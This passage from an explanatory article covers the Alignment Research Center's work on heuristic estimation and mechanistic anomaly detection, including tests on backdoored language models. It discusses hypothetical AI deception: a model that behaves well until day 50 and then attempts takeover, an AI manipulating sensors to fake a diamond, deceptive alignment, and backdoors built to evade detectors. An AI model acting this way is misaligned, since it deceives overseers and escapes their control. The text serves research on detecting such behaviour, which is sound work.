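This suggests combining arguments by treating each argument's estimate as a predictor and using linear regression to find the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error. This sum is accurate with respect to every predictor and is also self-accurate. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems.

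### Counting shared pairings

The first problem was to estimate the average product of n normal variables with mean 0. Leon Isserlis's 1918 theorem gives the exact answer as a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four variables have three pairings, but twenty have 654,729,075, and computing the sum is #P-hard in general.

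A sum over some of the pairings is a natural estimate, and it can sometimes cover many pairings with little computation. For instance, if the twenty variables form five groups of four, and each variable is paired only within its group, there are 3⁵ = 243 pairings, but their sum is a product of five sums of three terms each.

Combining two partial sums is harder because they may share pairings. If they share none, the best estimate is their total. If they are identical, adding them would count everything twice, so each should get a weight of ½. If they have the same number of pairings and share half of them, each should get a weight of ⅔. In general, when the covariances are independent standard normal draws, finding the weights by linear regression requires the exact number of shared pairings.

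Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the pairings two collections share is #P-hard. They did this by a reduction from #3SAT, the problem of counting the ways to make a logical formula true when each of its clauses involves three variables. From any such formula, they built two collections of pairings. One encodes a choice of true or false for every variable, and the other encodes a choice among the seven ways to satisfy each clause. The pairings that appear in both collections correspond exactly to the assignments that satisfy the formula, so a fast method of counting them would solve #3SAT.

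Assuming #P-hard problems have no fast solution, the theorem rules out only a fast way of finding the exact weighted sum. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that no fast algorithm can produce any other accurate combination. They found an approximate method that samples pairings from one collection and checks how many belong to the other, but it can take exponentially long if the two collections overlap almost completely, for example if both are exponentially large and differ by a single pairing. A modified form of regression might avoid this slowdown, but they expected it to lose self-accuracy.

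### Three estimates of a permanent

The second problem had a fast and accurate solution, but the solution was a bad one. The permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Each product takes one entry from every row and every column. Three simple estimates drop part of this rule:

- The row estimate takes a random entry from each row and ignores the columns, which gives 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5.
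- The column estimate ignores the rows instead and gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
- The whole-matrix estimate ignores both and gives 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

A natural way to combine the row and column estimates is to treat each as a correction to the whole-matrix estimate of 12.5. Accounting for the rows multiplies that estimate by 10.5/12.5 = 0.84, and accounting for the columns multiplies it by 12/12.5 = 0.96. If the two corrections are independent, both apply, and the estimate becomes 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08.

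For 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are independent standard normal draws, linear regression instead gives the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the whole-matrix estimate, plus ½. The table compares the two methods on the matrix above and on one with a single non-zero entry.

| Matrix rows | Permanent | Row | Column | Whole matrix | Regression | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
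| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.08 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

A matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent, so −1.5 is an impossible value. The multiplicative merge never gives a negative estimate for such a matrix, but it fails the accuracy test. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, the permanent averages 0.5, while the merge averages only about 0.41 if its value for the all-zero matrix is taken to be 0. The merge is also undefined for some matrices with negative entries, because the whole-matrix estimate can be 0 while the other two are not.

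Christiano and colleagues considered using one fixed number for every matrix without negative entries and regression for the rest. With the right numbers this could perhaps meet all the formal requirements, but it would discard all three estimates in the cases where they work best. They rejected accuracy as a property to aim for. They did not prove that accuracy and non-negative estimates are incompatible, so their case rests on a judgement about which merge is sensible. They also objected more generally that accuracy depends on a distribution D, and the choice of D seems arbitrary. They still believed that a good estimator should have unpredictable errors in some sense, but had no satisfactory definition.

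### From properties to a benchmark

By the time the paper appeared in October 2024, ARC was also describing its goal in another way, in which a heuristic argument could be a model of the probability distribution of a network's activations, built up layer by layer. Covariance propagation is a simple version of this that treats each layer's activations as jointly normal. ARC regarded activation modelling and heuristic estimation as two perspectives on the same approach, and thought a general solution would need models rich enough to represent almost any structure in a network.

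In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more measurable goal. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be roughly as long as the network's list of parameters, but no longer. The estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

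Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. An estimator with information about which bits matter can get the exact answer from 1,024 runs, one for each combination.

ARC has still not formally defined "mechanistic", beyond its earlier rule that a method must not generalise from samples. But it now had a test of whether a method was good enough, which was missing from the list of properties. By late 2025 it had methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. In 2026 ARC described more general methods for problems that involve averages of random products.

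The strongest published result is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and applies only when the target error is small.

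In experiments on networks of width 256 with the more common ReLU activation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for few of those operations.

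The advantage was especially large for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. That many samples would usually contain no instance of the event. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but training this way was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggested that the method may do worse here because its guarantees cover only random weights, and training changes the weights.

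Random networks also don't raise the problem that made the 2023 proposals fail. They have no learned structure to explain, so the estimator needs no explanation and has no arguments to merge. ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work on these, because the high-order cumulants may be the largest. In 2025 ARC could record the necessary information about the trained weights but was still looking for a fast way to use it.

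In 2026 ARC again turned to outside competitors, announcing a contest to improve its estimators for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It runs the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. According to AIcrowd's description, ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper.

Christiano has since made a stronger claim than the matching sampling principle. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC believes that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computation than estimates from the best empirical method. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include automatically finding explanations of trained networks, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thought there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

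## Detecting when a model behaves well for a different reason

ARC wanted a heuristic estimator mainly to detect mechanistic anomalies. A mechanistic anomaly is an input on which a model does well by its usual measure but for a different internal reason than in training. The hidden theft in the vault example is one such case.

In his December 2023 talk, Neyman described a model M and a dataset D on which M does exactly what people want. M then gets a high reward on a new input, x*, and the question is whether it does so for the same reasons as on D. The simplest approach is to check whether M's activations on x* are outliers compared with its activations on D. Neyman saw two problems with this. Naive outlier detection gives every direction in activation space the same weight, though some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It also works best if anomalies are a linear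 function of the activations, but the feature that matters could be, for example, the product of three activations.

A model may also process an unusual input in the usual way. Xu told Filan that if a network has learned to add and uses the same algorithm on two numbers larger than any it has seen, the method should not flag this. Conversely, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) pointed out that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input.

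### The procedure

Neyman described the method in terms of reward. It works the same way in terms of loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

1. Find a set of arguments Π that explains why the average loss in training is low, so that the estimator G, given Π, also returns a low average.
2. Take a new input on which the real loss is low, and have G estimate that loss from Π alone.
3. If the estimate is high, flag the input.

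G's estimate of the loss shows how much of the model's success the old reasons account for, while running the model gives only the real loss. Suppose the loss is 0 when the predicted images show a diamond and 1 when they don't. If G estimates 0.03 for a new input with a real loss of 0, the old reasons are enough to explain the diamond in the images. If G estimates 0.9, the diamond appears for some reason that Π leaves out.

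### A model that waits for day 50

Filan asked Xu about a model that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Filan suspected the takeover would not count as an anomaly, because the model follows the same plan every day.

Xu replied that if training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer applies. The method can flag this without anyone knowing what the model will do next.

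The same rule would flag a harmless model that saw only dates before 2024 in training and then encountered a later one. Xu thought such false alarms would be manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. After a million clean examples, only about one new input in a million should need a mechanism that appeared in none of them. People could inspect these cases and add the harmless ones to a list of normal mechanisms. This approach doesn't work if the world changes and the model has to keep doing new things.

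### Two sensors and one diamond

In Xu's other example, a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. They report it together 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the diamond is there half the time and triggers both sensors. An explanation of the training data has to include this common cause.

Sensors also make mistakes. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor independently has a 1% chance of reporting one. Both sensors then report a diamond in one in 10,000 of the cases without one, and these cases make up only about 0.01% of all the cases in which both report a diamond.

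Xu wanted an explanation to cover 99.9% of the model's behaviour in training. An explanation in which the two sensors never fail together passes this test easily. If a thief then takes the diamond and manipulates both sensors, that explanation still covers almost everything in training, but it does not cover both sensors reporting a diamond this time, so the method flags the input. If the diamond is really there, any explanation that passes the 99.9% test must include the diamond's effect on both sensors.

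In the general version, ARC chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of the training behaviour caused by tampering or other bad causes. It then considers every part of the full explanation that still covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, and looks for the one that explains the new case least well. The result depends on what the search may drop from the explanation. If it could drop individual inputs, it could always drop the new input and would flag every new case. ARC wanted choosing a part of the explanation to be more like picking terms from a sum.

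Even then, some false alarms would remain. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the search can drop any one of them. An input that relies on the dropped mechanism then looks the same as tampering. ARC thought a smaller ε would make this manageable.

### New but harmless actions

Filan objected that a good guard sometimes has to do something new, and gave the example of the devil demanding a game of chess for the diamond. Xu called the objection "extremely valid" and agreed that winning at chess was probably a different mechanism from building walls against robbers.

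ARC responded by requiring the normal reason only in the last step, from the diamond to the sensors. The diamond may be safe for any reason, as long as the sensors report the diamond because it is there. ARC therefore added a condition to the search that the partial explanation must account for the camera's reading and the scale's reading separately on the new input. The search then tests whether that explanation can still fail to account for both readings together.

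If the AI has built a new kind of wall, the explanation has to include the wall and the safe diamond to account for either sensor's reading. It already has to include the diamond's effect on both sensors, so it also accounts for both readings together. If the AI has manipulated the sensors, the explanation can include each manipulation but leave out their combination.

Xu illustrated this with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three build a wall, the fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. The cheapest way to turn on both sensors is to pull the last two levers. The added condition rules out that plan and leaves the plan of pulling the first three to build the wall.

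Filan objected that a competent AI's intention to show a diamond could be a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that the explanation would have to go through the particular steps the AI took, but admitted he found this area confusing.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was more doubtful. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagined a robber attacking with a swarm of nanobots and the AI shooting them down with nanobots of its own. He found it hard to believe that any method would treat this as normal while still flagging tampering. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly different drill, though his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish to cause them.

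Matolcsi understood ARC's proposal to rely on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors contradicting each other, while a half-finished defence normally does not. This fails if the robber also attacks the cameras. If an honest AI defended all of them but half of its actions were missing, some cameras would show a false picture, and the method would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also doubted that the test would work if an AI hired people to do the tampering, and he knew of no concrete way to run it.

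### Training data that may not be clean

The method assumes that the model behaved well in training for good reasons. If the AI was already deceiving the sensors during training, deception is part of the normal explanation. In a discussion with Filan, Xu suggested starting with a randomly initialised model, which is too incoherent to hack anything, and then checking whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more capable model. He did not know how this would work in detail.

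A related worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Matolcsi argued that such a model might betray people for the same reason it behaved well in training, since it always does whatever helps it gain power. It might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training.

ARC had given a partial answer in 2022, using the example of a model that predicts videos but has the goal of producing paperclips. In training, the model's predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During a rebellion, its predictions vary because its strategy changes. ARC hoped to distinguish the two sources of variation even though both involve the same parts of the model. The distinction would not help if the model's strategy had already been affecting its answers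 in training.

### Is there anything useful to explain?

A commenter on ARC's June 2023 hiring post made the more basic criticism that the 2022 paper had not convinced them its open problems were useful. The paper mentioned possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in the final appendix. Christiano called the criticism reasonable and agreed that ARC's writing on the uses was unclear and incomplete. He was fairly convinced that estimators would help, and said ARC had concentrated on designing them because it considered their design the main technical risk.

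Matolcsi was most concerned that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. An explanation has to treat this as a bare fact, but if it treats "the model behaves nicely when asked" the same way, it will miss deception. A search for explanations could also waste compute rediscovering gravity if the model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two.

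Xu answered that ordinary training already makes this kind of choice, since a model learns some facts separately and compresses others into general rules without anyone specifying which. Xu thought a search for explanations could do the same if its loss function matched the training process closely enough. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find whatever improves performance, while the search must find deception even when that would not improve performance.

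ARC changed its position in 2026. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept without explanation only facts about the outside data, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should be for something simpler. The new position distinguishes more clearly between what ARC must explain and what it can assume, but ARC has yet to test it on a network trained on real-world data.

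### Tests on real networks

ARC suggested testing anomaly detection on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. A backdoored model has two known mechanisms, so researchers can easily check whether a detector can distinguish them. The tests that followed used simpler statistical methods instead of heuristic arguments.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as short Python programs. A protector and a robber run code that can change the vault's contents, and three measurements report the contents' shine, their hardness and whether they include a diamond. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and diamond measurements. The training data had 5,000 examples without tampering and 20,000 others,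 10% of which falsely passed all three measurements. Across this and three other datasets, the detection techniques beat simple baselines in most cases but left considerable room for improvement.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names such as Bob. Anomaly detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to identify Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

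Johnston and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector that learned only from trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some scored a perfect 1.0 on addition, but the average for Llama on the sentiment task was only 0.53, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

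*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its method makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with trusted examples suggests an anomaly. The table gives AUROC scores for detecting backdoors in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

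| Backdoor | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method averaged 0.93 on backdoored image classifiers, on a scale where 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing. The best earlier defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the method's score fell to 0.63 and the earlier defence's fell to 0.59.

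Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, which is encouraging for the problem of unclean data. Harmless novelty remains a problem because the method also separates unfamiliar kinds of images from normal ones. Keenan and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but the same sensitivity could cause false alarms when an AI has to defend a diamond in new ways.

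### Rare failures and safe distillation

ARC also hoped to use heuristic arguments to estimate the probability of very rare failures. If a failure is much rarer than one in n, a test on n random inputs will almost always miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a test cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Christiano had sketched a use for better estimates in his June 2023 reply to the commenter. Suppose a trusted check can recognise catastrophic actions but is too slow to run all the time. An adversary looks for a distribution of inputs on which the model is especially likely to fail the check. The estimator calculates the logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Nobody has to produce an example of the failure, so this could work for triggers that people can recognise but cannot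 create in the lab.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi recalled a hard case that Christiano had proposed and ARC had not solved. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution written beforehand would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

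Matolcsi also reported that ARC's first method for language models did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that samples likely failures more often and then corrects for this. In other work on the problem, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

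Safe distillation is a simpler version of anomaly detection. A slow, trusted model can solve a task by reasoning at length, and developers train a faster model to give the same answers. They then want to detect when the fast model gives a different answer, without running the slow one. "Anomaly" is well defined here because it just means that the two models disagree. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC thought it would have to solve this case to solve the general one. Matolcsi doubted that ARC could solve it. A strong chess program and an exhaustive search of every line of play may often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the program's activations to parts of the search.

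### The researchers' own odds

Xu told Filan in July 2023 that the odds of success within about five years were one in seven, and that ARC would most likely "just get nothing". If the approach worked at all, he expected it to work in new situations as well as familiar ones. He hoped its strongest form would solve both deceptive alignment and eliciting latent knowledge.

Christiano's 2026 estimate of roughly 10% is for a different goal, with no deadline. *Returning to ARC* also requires the automatic explanations to work for networks trained on real-world data and to answer questions that sampling cannot, but it doesn't require a working anomaly detector. The lower number therefore doesn't show that ARC has become less confident about the plan Xu described.
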